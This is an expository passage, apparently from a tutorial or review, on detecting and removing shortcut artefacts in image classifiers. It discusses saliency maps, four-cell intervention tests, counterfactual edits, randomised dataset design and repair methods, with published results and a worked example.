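- **False alarm:** how similar the two networks' maps are when the images have the mark.

When the researchers knew what the mark was, the maps could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. The maps did not conclusively separate faulty networks from normal ones when the images had no mark. Some maps also made a normal network appear to rely on the mark when it did not, the same error Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

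The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog breed classifier. The explanations they saw included SmoothGrad maps and two methods that don't produce maps, while a control condition showed only the predictions. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

None of the explanations worked for people without the warning. Even with the warning, only one was effective, and only for visible marks. That method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user has already specified, such as stripes. So a map can highlight a known mark and still not help people judge the classifier.

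This seems to contradict the wolf experiment, where nearly all the students mentioned the snow after seeing the maps. But the researchers had asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart, and many had thought of the background before seeing a map.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that maps contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see in them. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which learned to tell from a single map whether the network that produced it had a shortcut. For each kind of mark, they used pictures of simple shapes to train 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They trained the second classifier on maps from 70 of each and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each.

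The second classifier was right 79.9% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83.1% for a stripe and 71.7% for noise over the whole image. It often detected the shortcut even when the mark was missing, and was right 83.7% of the time for images that lacked the square but came from the class that normally had it. This agrees with Birchfield's peaks on empty corners.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised how Adebayo and colleagues compared maps. They simulated perfect maps, which always highlighted the feature a network was using, and useless maps of random noise. In the comparison for unknown marks, the similarity score was 0.991 for the perfect maps and 0.996 for the random ones, where 1 means identical. Because the score hardly differs between perfect and useless maps, it is poor evidence that real maps lack information.

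The criticism doesn't affect the study of 200 people. The second classifier also isn't a practical replacement for them, because it needed maps from 140 networks whose faults the researchers already knew. A team with one network and an unknown fault has no comparable set of maps to train it on.

People sometimes discover unexpected artefacts with a saliency map. Dietterich found the bubbles in his insect photographs that way, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tags. Both artefacts were visible objects in the images that the researchers examined. These cases are weak evidence of the success rate, however, because people rarely publish accounts of maps that revealed nothing. Lapuschkin and colleagues themselves missed the borders around the aeroplanes until they clustered the maps.

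A team with a synthetic training set has an advantage over somebody with only unmarked photographs, because its training files contain the artefact. To confirm a visible mark, Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps of images that contain it and explaining the score for the class it accompanies. In the example of the 2,000 photographs, that means mapping the "target" score for the 1,000 edited files. Those maps would probably highlight the corner, but if the export software had left a slight tint instead, they might look normal.

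## Tests that change the image and watch the prediction

A saliency map estimates which pixels mattered to a prediction, but changing the image and running the classifier again is a more direct check. If a team repaints the white pixel in an edited photograph to match the wall around it, and the classifier's answer changes from "target" to "no target", the pixel must have caused the change, because the rest of the file is the same. Occlusion maps also use edits, but they involve covering every region of an image in turn. This test changes one suspected clue in many images.

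Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) found in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* that a gradient map and an image edit can give conflicting results. Their network recognised objects in COCO photographs. For one picture of a person with a tennis racket, a gradient map seemed to show that the network wasn't relying on the person. But the network no longer detected the racket after they removed the person, and it still detected a racket after they removed the racket. Across the photographs with both, hiding the people changed the network's prediction about the racket 63% of the time.

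The test requires a suspected artefact, which may be identified from a saliency map or from knowing how the files were made. The edit must also leave no new trace. Plumb and colleagues covered objects with grey boxes, and a network that has rarely seen a grey box may react to the box as well as to the missing object. In the white-pixel example, the team should copy the colour of a neighbouring pixel and save the result in a lossless format, since saving a JPEG again would change the whole picture. As a control, the team can make the same kind of change to a different pixel. If the prediction changes just as much, the classifier is probably responding to the editing and not to the white pixel.

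### The four-cell test

A fuller version of the test uses every combination of target and mark. The team could take the 200 camera photographs, half of which show the target, and make a copy of each with the corner pixel painted white. That gives 100 images of each kind. Let a, b, c and d be the average predicted probability of "target" for images with both the target and the mark, the target only, the mark only, and neither. Then

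effect of the mark = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2

effect of the target = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

The mark's effect is the change in probability from adding it, averaged over two cases, one with the target in view and one without the target. The table compares the white-pixel rule with an invented classifier that uses both the mark and the target.

| | White-pixel rule | Classifier using both clues |
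|---|---|---|
| a: target and mark | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| b: target only | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| c: mark only | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| d: neither | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Effect of the mark | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Effect of the target | 0 | 0.52 |

The same 400 images also give the accuracies on the congruent, incongruent and neutral tests. The congruent images are the 100 with both target and mark and the 100 with neither, and the white-pixel rule's accuracy on them is 100%. The incongruent images are the 100 with only the target and the 100 with only the mark, and the rule's accuracy on them is 0%. The neutral images are the 200 original photographs. None has the mark, so the rule predicts "no target" for all of them and its accuracy is 50%.

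The classifier that uses both clues would be harder to detect. If every image scores close to its group's average and the cut-off is 0.5, this classifier gets 100% on the congruent and neutral tests. It gets 50% on the incongruent test because it accepts every image that has only the mark.

Each photograph appears with and without the white pixel, so differences between photographs can't distort the pixel's measured effect. Those differences can distort the target's measured effect if, for example, most of the photographs with the target were taken outdoors. Using the edited training files for this test would be worse, because every target in them also has a pasted edge.

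The differences a − b and c − d are worth reporting separately as well as averaged. On unedited photographs, Plumb and colleagues' network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they weren't. But in photographs without a racket, the false detection rate was only half a percentage point higher when people were present, so a test that only added people to such photographs would have shown almost no effect.

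Comparing unedited photographs avoids the grey boxes, but rackets photographed without people may also be smaller or harder to see. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and agree, so the network very probably relied on people.

Plumb and colleagues ran their edits on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 where hiding one object changed the network's prediction about the other at least 40% of the time. Some clues counted against an object; for example, the network had learned that a cat makes a tie less likely. In a separate experiment, they linked the two objects very strongly in each of 13 pairs, and for five of the pairs the network lost little or no accuracy when the link no longer held. So a correlation in the training data makes a clue worth testing, but doesn't prove that the network uses it.

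Sometimes the training data already contain examples where a cue appears without its usual label. *UNMASK* describes a preliminary check for text classifiers that uses such examples. If the model predicts the cue's usual label on them significantly more often than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to further testing. The 2,000 photographs contain no such examples, since the white pixel never appears without the target, so the team has to make them.

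*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) cautions that a model that struggles to tell dog breeds apart often makes mistakes because it has learned too little or confuses similar classes, so its errors are poor evidence of a shortcut. The four-cell test partly avoids this problem by measuring how much the same photograph's score changes when the mark appears, as well as whether the answer is right.

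### Tests that need no suspect

If the team doesn't suspect a particular artefact, it can cover the target in every picture and train a new network to predict the original labels from what remains. The pictures without the target need covers of the same shapes in the same range of positions, or the covers will reveal the class. If the new network does better than guessing, something outside the covered area predicts the label. In the example, the network would reach 100% accuracy by using the corner pixel. Training on one quarter of the picture at a time would then narrow down where the artefact is.

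This test misses any trace that lies entirely under the cover, such as the pasted edge. It can also raise a false alarm, because roads are a reasonable clue to cars. It shows only that a clue is available, and the original network may not have learned it.

An even cheaper check is to average the images in each class pixel by pixel and subtract one average from the other. The corner pixel has a brightness of 1 in every edited file. If it averages 0.4 in the unedited photographs, the difference is 0.6. At a pixel with no real difference between the classes, suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25. With 1,000 images per class, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

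0.25 × √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.011.

Even among several million pixels, the largest chance difference would usually be no more than about 0.06, so the corner would stand out clearly.

The subtraction can't find a mark that moves, because very few images have the mark in any given position. It would also miss a grey mark with a brightness of exactly 0.4. Comparing the variances would catch the grey mark, since that pixel never changes in the edited files but does in the others. For compression and resizing traces, the team would do better to compare the average strength of each wave in the Fourier transform, as Wimmer and colleagues did with generated images. All these comparisons need images of the same size, and shrinking the files first could erase a single-pixel mark.

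The team can also train a very small model. A model with a single weight on the corner pixel would classify all 2,000 files correctly, which is suspicious if the target is hard to recognise. Dagaev and colleagues tested this idea on the coloured digits and on small photographs in which they had made texture a clue to the class. The small network scored 70.1% on the altered photographs and 8.5% on ordinary ones, while the large network scored 88.0% and 41.4%.

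The gap between the two networks on the altered photographs was about 18 points, much larger than on the coloured digits, so it's hard to set a fixed warning threshold. A small model can also miss a clue that only a larger one can detect. To check whether the task is simply easy, the team could train the same small model on images of the target from another source.

Finally, the team can test the trained classifier on photographs from an independent source, taken by different people with different equipment. A classifier that relies on the white pixel scores lower on these. But a lower score can also mean that the new photographs are harder, and the new source may have the same fault if it used the same export software. A good score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, as Palepu and Beam's experiment with stamped X-rays showed.

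### Classifying images from 5% of their pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for clues in ordinary datasets by removing as much of each image as they could. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, they define overinterpretation as a classifier's strong reliance on parts of an image that mean nothing to a person as evidence for a class.

For each CIFAR-10 image, researchers repeatedly removed the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its answer. They stopped when 5% of the pixels remained, about 51 of 1,024, and set the removed pixels to a uniform colour. For comparison, they also kept a random 5% of the pixels. The table shows accuracy on test images for three kinds of network.

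| Training images | Test images | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Full | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Full | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The networks were nearly as accurate on the selected pixels as on whole images, and their average confidence was 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher. Four people who tried to classify images from the selected pixels alone were right 19.2% of the time.

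On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster version of the method that removes many pixels at once. A standard network, Inception v3, needed an average of only 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels tended to lie along the borders, away from the object, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on a selected 10% of each image, its accuracy was 71.4% on test images reduced in the same way, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images.

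Their abstract says this shows that border pixels are sufficient for training and testing. That is a little too strong, because the selected pixels were different in every image and were concentrated near the borders rather than confined to them.

One objection is that the networks had never seen, during training, images with 95% of their pixels missing, so their confidence might be a quirk of how they handle unfamiliar inputs. The networks trained on full images did no better than guessing on the random pixels, which gives this objection some support.

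Masked images may be unfamiliar to a network trained on whole ones, so Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the selected pixels alone. After seeing thousands of masked images, these networks classified new ones accurately. The researchers conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset.

The answer is incomplete, because the original network had selected the pixels that best supported its own prediction. A new network could therefore learn to infer that prediction from the positions of the surviving pixels. This would also explain why one ResNet-18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, while a second ResNet-18, also trained on full images, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues think instead that the data contain many predictive patterns and that each network learns its own, and both explanations could be partly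 right.

The random pixels can't reveal a prediction in this way, but networks trained on them still reached about 50% accuracy, five times the rate expected from guessing. So a few scattered pixels carry real information about the class, though much of it may be legitimate, such as the overall colour of a frog. Training on the same narrow strip along the border of every image would be a cleaner test of whether the borders predict the class.

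The objection matters less for small edits, because a photograph with one repainted pixel is still an ordinary photograph, unlike one with a large grey box. When a test needs large covers, trying several colours or filling the covered area with plausible scenery makes the result less likely to depend on the cover.

### Edits by generative models

Researchers have used generative models to change features that, unlike a single pixel, are not easy to paint over. A pacemaker is hard to remove from a chest X-ray by hand without leaving a trace, and the zoom level in the lemon photographs can't be painted over at all.

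Müller and colleagues, who found the lemon clue, used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses each image into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the image from that list. Training encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as brightness or position. The team used lists of 10 or 32 numbers and looked for the numbers that differed most between classes. One measure they used was the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values for one class would have to move to match those for the other. If one class has the values 0 and 1 and the other has 3 and 4, the distance is 3.

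A person then watches how the rebuilt image changes as one number goes from its lowest to its highest value. In the lemon photographs, the number with the largest distance controlled the zoom. In a collection of chest X-rays for diagnosing COVID-19, it controlled the patient's position, and infected patients appeared closer to the scanner. The shortcut was among the top three numbers in all six datasets tested, including one of speech recordings. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the method exposed gender as a clue, while heatmaps only highlighted features such as hair and eyes.

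Most of these shortcuts were already known, so the people judging the images had a good idea of what to look for. The method also examines the dataset rather than a particular classifier, so it can't show whether a classifier has learned the clue. It would probably miss the white pixel too. Rebuilding one pixel correctly hardly improves the image as a whole, so the autoencoder is unlikely to use one of its few numbers to encode it.

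Another approach uses software to change an image as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes. A person then looks at what is different in the new image, called a counterfactual image. Delzer and Bender show an example in which the software was supposed to turn an unsmiling face into a smiling one. It made a watermark more opaque and left the mouth unchanged, which suggests that the classifier was relying on the watermark.

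Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, use a diffusion model to add or remove the suspected clue, such as a pacemaker, instead of changing the answer. A mask confines the changes to a small area. They measure how far the classifier's predicted probability moves. Their method took about 46 minutes for 1,000 portraits, compared with just over 12 hours for the earlier method they adapted.

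The test used classifiers trained on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the condition also had the suspected clue. In the 50% version, the clue was balanced, so it didn't predict the condition. The table shows the average change in predicted probability, ignoring its direction.

| Images with the condition that had the clue | Pacemaker, enlarged heart | Chest drain, collapsed lung | Ruler, malignant skin lesion | Smile, age |
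|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The changes were larger for classifiers trained on more biased data, as expected. But even with balanced training, removing or adding a pacemaker changed the prediction by 0.12 on average, so a change of that size does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. Keeping the direction of each change makes the result clearer. Removing pacemakers lowered the average probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 for the most biased classifier and raised it by 0.01 for the balanced one. Some of the 0.12 therefore came from increases and decreases that cancel out when the signs are kept. The four-cell formulas also keep the signs, so they have the same advantage.

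Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can change too much, and in some portraits the software altered more than the smile. A diffusion model trained on biased images might also learn to associate pacemakers with heart disease and remove signs of the disease along with the pacemaker. To reduce this risk, they trained the network that guides the medical edits only on images from patients with the disease.

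Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer generator in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. The suspected clue was the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient, front to back or back to front, which affects the whole image. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on ten datasets with an increasingly strong link between direction and effusion. They then used the generator to switch the direction in test images.

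Switching the direction changed the classifier's answer for 11% of images when the link was weakest and 47% when it was strongest. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so somebody with only one of these classifiers and no unbiased test set wouldn't notice the problem from the AUC. As a control, the researchers also flipped the original images, shifted them slightly and varied their colours. The share of answers changed by these edits stayed flat as the link grew stronger.

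The control didn't pass images through the generator, so it can't rule out that the classifiers reacted to traces the generator left. Such traces could account for part of the 11%, but they don't explain the rise to 47% well, since the same generator edited the images for all ten classifiers. The 11% also isn't a true baseline, because even in the least biased dataset, 17.9% of the back-to-front images showed effusion, compared with 9.9% of the others.

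It's less certain that the generator changed only the direction. After one version of the generator switched the direction, separate effusion classifiers agreed with the original label on 73% of images, compared with 81% when it changed the patient's apparent sex. Those classifiers also make mistakes, but the lower figure may mean that the edit sometimes added or removed signs of fluid. If so, a changed prediction could be correct.

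## Preparing training images so that artefacts carry no information about the label

An artefact that is equally likely in every class carries no information about the label, so a classifier can't use it as a shortcut. In symbols, if P(artefact | target) = P(artefact | no target), then P(target | artefact) = P(target). Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) apply this to medical images in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*. They expect black borders, hairs and reflections to do little harm if they occur evenly in all classes, but to mislead a network if most of them occur in one class.

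Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, found that dark corners were more common in images of melanomas than in other images. A dermatoscope, the magnifier that doctors use to examine skin, has a round field of view that often leaves the corners of the picture dark. About half of the 7,848 training images showed melanomas. Dark corners appeared in 1,657 of the melanoma images and 451 of the others, so 79% of the images with dark corners showed melanomas. A rule that labels images with dark corners "melanoma" and all others "other" would be right about 65% of the time without using any information from the skin.

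Two artefacts can reveal the label together even when neither does alone. Suppose a slight tint and a thin border each appear in half the images of each class. If every target image has both or neither, and every other image has exactly one, the combination determines the label. Checking known artefacts one at a time would miss this. It is safer to assign each image's class at random before any processing and then process all the images the same way.

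### Removing, sharing or varying a trace

A team can make an artefact equally likely in every class by removing it from every image, adding it to every image, or varying it at random regardless of class.

Removing an artefact works if the team knows what it is and can remove it without adding another. In the example of the 2,000 photographs, somebody could repaint the white pixel in the 1,000 edited files. But if the repair software also compresses those files again, the extra compression identifies the target. Müller and colleagues, who simulated dust and other camera faults, warn that cleaning a dataset without creating new artefacts is still a difficult research problem.

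If every image is given the artefact, nobody needs to know what the artefact is. The usual way to do this is a sham edit, which applies the full editing procedure to an image without adding the target. The procedure has to be complete because some tools alter more than the part being edited. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu found that a detector classified 91% of real photographs as fake after only passing them through the part of an AI editor that compresses and rebuilds the picture.

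Sham edits are also useful when the editing removes the target. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification* (2026) describes using a generative model to paint over lesions and produce pictures of healthy skin. Human reviewers kept 309 of 334 results and rejected the rest for visible faults, but the model may also leave traces that people don't notice. If a classifier has to distinguish these pictures from pictures of lesions, the same model should also repaint a patch of ordinary skin in each lesion picture.

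A mark shared by all the training images can still have a small effect if the photographs the classifier is later used on lack it. In the two-feature model, such a mark gets no weight when the classes are the same size. If 60% of the images show the target, the mark favours the more common class and eventually adds ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, to every training image's score. A camera photograph, where the mark's value is −3 instead of +3, then scores 0.81 lower than a training image with the same content. The target feature contributes 2.9, so this would change only close decisions.

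When a team can neither remove an artefact nor copy it exactly into the other class's images, it helps to vary the artefact at random, for example by blending pasted edges in several different ways. This fails if all the variants share a feature that the other class lacks.

*PCaPaint* (Lippenszky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on painting artificial tumours into prostate scans, gives an example involving an earlier image generator. That generator learned from scans in which flat grey covered the tumour, and it could reproduce the grey patch instead of painting a tumour. A classifier trained on its output might then have learned to detect grey patches.

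Lippenszky and colleagues filled the area with random noise instead, so that copying the filling works less well. On one type of scan, this change alone raised the accuracy of the painted area from 12.4 to 16.3 decibels, or roughly 60% less squared error.

### When only some of the traces are random

Removing one shortcut can make a classifier worse on some images if another remains. Alavi (2026) explains this in *Peel, Don't Whack* with a simple sum. Each clue adds its strength to the score when it agrees with the label and subtracts it when it doesn't, and the classifier is right if the total is positive.

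Suppose a classifier adds up three clues to the label, with strengths of 2 for the target, 3 for a corner patch and 4 for a tint. If the patch agrees with the label but the tint contradicts it, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. If the team randomises the patch in training, the patch no longer affects the output, and the total for the same image falls to 2 − 4 = −2 because nothing offsets the tint except the target. The worst case still improves, since the total for an image where both the patch and the tint contradict the label rises from −5 to −2. If the team randomises the tint as well, the total is 2 for every image.

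Alavi tested randomising artefacts on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs with four marks: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained on these images was 99.2% accurate on similar test images but 0% accurate on the worst combination of marks. Randomising all four marks raised the worst result to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

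As predicted, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points when Alavi randomised a mark that agreed with the label but left another that contradicted it. A team that fixes one artefact should therefore test combinations of the others before concluding that the fix helped or harmed the classifier.

Edits can also harm training by damaging the target. In composite pictures of birds, Alavi randomised the background but left a watermark that also predicted the label. The lowest accuracy for any combination of clues was 93.4%. This fell to 63.4% when 5% of the edited training pictures showed the wrong kind of bird for their label.

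### Redesigning the 2,000 photographs

Instead of editing only one class, the team could start again from the 2,000 source pictures as follows:

1. Assign 1,000 pictures to each class at random.
2. Paste the target into one class and a variety of other objects into the other, using the same tools, sizes and range of positions.
3. Shuffle the list of jobs and give each editor equal numbers from both classes.
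4. Export all 2,000 files in one batch with the same software, format and settings.
5. Split the files by source picture, so that all versions of a picture are either in the training set or in the test set.
6. Keep the 200 camera photographs, which have never passed through the editing or export software, for the final test.

Without random assignment, an editor might choose pictures with an empty space for the target, and that space would then be a clue to the label.

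An easier sham edit would be to cut out part of a picture and paste it back in the same place. This reproduces the export bug but not the other traces of a real edit, because the target's pixels come from another photograph with its own lighting, noise and compression. Pasting in other objects matches the real edit more closely. The objects need to vary, though. If every sham edit adds a red box, a network could learn that a picture without one contains the target. Somebody should also check a sample of the sham edits for any that added the target by mistake.

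Even a good sham edit can't give the non-target images an artefact that is inside the target itself. If the editor pastes the same cut-out 1,000 times and the cut-out has a white speck, only target images will have the speck, so the team needs many photographs of the target, preferably from more than one camera.

Shuffling the jobs protects against changes during the work. Suppose an update makes the editing program leave a faint mark from the 1,201st file onwards. If the editor finishes all the target pictures first, all 800 marked files belong to the other class, and a rule based on the mark is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 files. With a random order, each class gets about 400 marked files, usually give or take 22, so the rule's accuracy is usually between about 48% and 52%. Dietterich recommended this kind of randomisation after the trouble with the bubbles, and it works even for causes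 nobody has thought of.

When the team makes several versions of each picture, it matters that all versions of a picture go into the same split. With five versions of each and a random 80/20 split of the files, about 99.8% of test files (1 − 0.2⁴) would have at least one other version in the training set, so a network could score well by remembering scenes.

The export bug now puts the white pixel in every training and test file, so the white-pixel rule labels all of them "target". The table assumes that each test set has equal numbers of images from both classes.

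| Rule | 400 held-out files, original design | 400 held-out files, new design | 200 camera photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White pixel means target | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect detector of the target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The held-out score now distinguishes a network that has learned the target from one that has learned the pixel. A network that relied only on the pixel could not get its training loss below 0.69, so it would have to use something else in the images to do better.

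The network might still learn a different artefact, for example if the target and the other pasted objects came from different cameras, so the team should finish with the camera photographs and the four-cell test.

The control edits in that test should be as similar as possible to the suspected edits. Alavi's software flagged an edit as a possible shortcut if it changed a network's score more than flips, crops and small colour changes did. It wrongly flagged 10 of 30 harmless edits, such as replacing one background with another of the same type. It flagged none of them when they were compared with harmless edits of the same kind.

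### What preprocessing does to a mark

Most training software shrinks photographs before passing them to the network. If it averages a 4,000-by-3,000 photograph down to 224 by 224 pixels, a single white pixel keeps about 1/239 of its contrast. On a wall of brightness 0.4, a white pixel of brightness 1 raises the new pixel's brightness by 0.6/239, or about 0.0025.

That is too little for the mark to show up in a comparison of the class averages. A network might still detect it on a smooth wall by comparing neighbouring pixels, unless rounding hides the difference.

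If the software shrinks a photograph from 12 million pixels to 50,176 by keeping one of every 239, a one-pixel mark at a given place has a 1 in 239 chance of surviving. When the photographs are all the same size, the software keeps the same positions in each, so the mark survives in all the marked files or in none. A mark that survives makes up a share of the image 239 times larger than before. Changing the resizing method could therefore create or remove the shortcut without anyone editing a picture.

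Averaging won't protect against larger marks, because a white rectangle of 36 by 27 pixels completely fills at least one new pixel wherever it is.

Cropping removes marks near the edge, but cutting the width and height by 10% each also discards 19% of the picture, including any part of the target there. Round dermatoscope pictures lose more, because the largest square that fits inside a circle covers only 64% of it. Pewton and Yap point out that such a crop can cut off the edge of a lesion.

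Blurring weakens fine traces but also spreads them. If each pixel becomes the average of the 3-by-3 block around it, a single white pixel on black becomes nine pixels with 1/9 of the original brightness, and a network can add them up again. Stronger blurring can hide the traces of resizing and warping, but it would also hide the target if that were a finely printed batch code.

Saving every file again as a low-quality JPEG can hide differences in earlier compression. In the earlier example, saving a file twice left gaps in the strengths of its wave patterns. If the team then saves all the files with a rounding step of 40, strengths from 0 to 60 become 0, 40 or 80 however the files were saved before, and the gaps disappear. But any wave pattern weaker than 20 also disappears, which could include faint texture in the target. With a small step, the old differences may survive.

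Rescaling an image's brightness can remove an artefact by accident. Nikulins and colleagues took some brain scans without a tumour, changed the black background pixels from 0 to 1, and labelled the scans "tumour". Three kinds of network then classified every test scan with the altered background as a tumour. Rescaling each scan so that its darkest value is 0 would erase this artefact, but if even one background pixel were still 0, the others would stay above 0 after rescaling.

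Random augmentation is hard to rely on for the same reason. Müller and colleagues cropped, flipped and shifted their images after adding the simulated camera faults. The dust mark did no damage on ImageNette, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy on clean images from 90.0% to 78.5%. The other three faults reduced it to between 47.9% and 51.1%. Random colour changes also do harm when colour is part of the evidence, as it often is in skin disease.

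### Cleaning the dark corners

Pewton and Yap removed the dark corners by cropping the larger borders and filling in the remaining black areas from the surrounding skin. They tried two filling methods, Telea and Navier–Stokes, and trained 18 kinds of network on each version of the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the three best.

| Network | Original images | Telea filling | Navier–Stokes filling |
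|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionResNetV2 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| DenseNet121 | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 75% | 79% | 77% |

Removing the corners did not clearly improve performance. One network got slightly worse and two got slightly better, differences that Pewton and Yap call marginal.

The corners may still have been harmful, because the validation images had the same imbalance as the training images. Dark corners appeared on 405 melanomas and 118 other lesions, so they would have helped a network that used them to tell the classes apart. A network that switched from the corners to the lesion could therefore get the same score. To measure the benefit of that switch, the researchers would have needed test images in which dark corners were equally common in both classes.

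InceptionResNetV2 correctly classified one lesion as not a melanoma, but classified it as a melanoma after the researchers added medium or large dark corners to the image. Grad-CAM maps of another image highlighted the corners before cleaning and the lesion afterwards. These examples suggest that the network used the corners, but don't show how often.

Filling in the dark corners also left marks: a thin black line around the old boundary with the Telea method, and a visible change of colour with Navier–Stokes. Only images with dark corners needed filling, so about 42% of the melanomas and 11% of the other training images could have these marks, and a network could learn them instead. Putting the same round mask on every image would avoid this, though it would hide skin in pictures that had no dark corners.

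Changing the images has helped more clearly in other cases. Mital and colleagues eventually raised their detector's mean average precision from 94.6 to 96.1 by revising the rendered vehicles. Alavi's bird pictures had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising both raised the lowest accuracy for any combination from 66.5% to 98.2%. Alavi could change each shortcut exactly, which is seldom possible with ordinary photographs.

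### When the team can't remake the images

When the source images no longer exist or nobody can remove the artefact, the team can change how it trains the network or repair the network afterwards.

One approach adds a penalty to the training loss when a saliency map gives importance to the wrong part of the image:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. Somebody has to mark the right part, usually by outlining the target in every training image.

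Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested shortcuts using pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture, and it matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They then measured accuracy on pictures with randomly assigned shortcuts.

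Penalising importance outside the clothing, or training the maps to match its outline, increased the share of importance that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. Using the same outlines to train the network on extra pictures of the clothing alone improved accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points on average. This worked better for the square and the background than for the tint, because the tint also covered the clothing. All these gains are somewhat overstated, since Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by its results on the same test images.

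A network can keep a gradient penalty low and still rely on the artefact, because a pixel with a gradient of 0 can contribute most of the score. A better-looking saliency map is therefore poor evidence that the network has stopped using the artefact.

Another approach is to retrain only the last layer of a trained network, using images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This is quick, but it can work only if the earlier layers already detect the target. The table shows Alavi's results for the worst combination of target and marks.

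| Training | Birds, pretrained ResNet-50 | Cats and dogs, ResNet-18 trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 66.5% | 0% |
| Last layer retrained on randomised images | 95.7% | 19.0% |
| Whole network retrained on randomised images | 98.2% | 71.3% |

Alavi's explanation is that the network trained from scratch had never learned to represent the animals. The two experiments also used different marks and tasks of different difficulty, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

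The retrained network's earlier layers haven't changed, so they can still detect the artefact. *Association Restoration Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a shortcut that seems to have gone can be brought back. Its test cases include skin images with a timestamp.

A few well-chosen counterexamples can also help. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), a network had learned to associate a small patch with cars in CIFAR-10. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its predictions, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without the patch. Further training on images that contradicted the association raised accuracy on cars from 48.3% to 80.5% and reduced the share of changed predictions to about 10.1%, still about eight times the rate for the network trained without the patch.

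These repairs usually require somebody to know what the artefact is and which images contain it. Delzer and Bender compared several methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. The most consistent method, which adds generated counterfactual images to the training data, was also the only one that didn't need artefact labels. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce those labels for the other methods, but it worked poorly with complex features and with very rare counterexamples. The validation data also contained too few counterexamples to choose settings such as λ reliably.

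Alavi tried to automate the search for unknown shortcuts by having AI models describe the pictures a network got wrong and suggest what to change. On the bird pictures, this method found both the background and the watermark. The repaired network's worst result was 98.0% with exact edits and 78.9% with edits from a generative model. On the datasets where Alavi could check, between 14% and 43% of the generated edits that passed inspection had changed the type of background.

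A team that has found the white pixel in its 1,000 edited files hardly needs these repairs, because it can re-export all 2,000 pictures through corrected software and train a new network.
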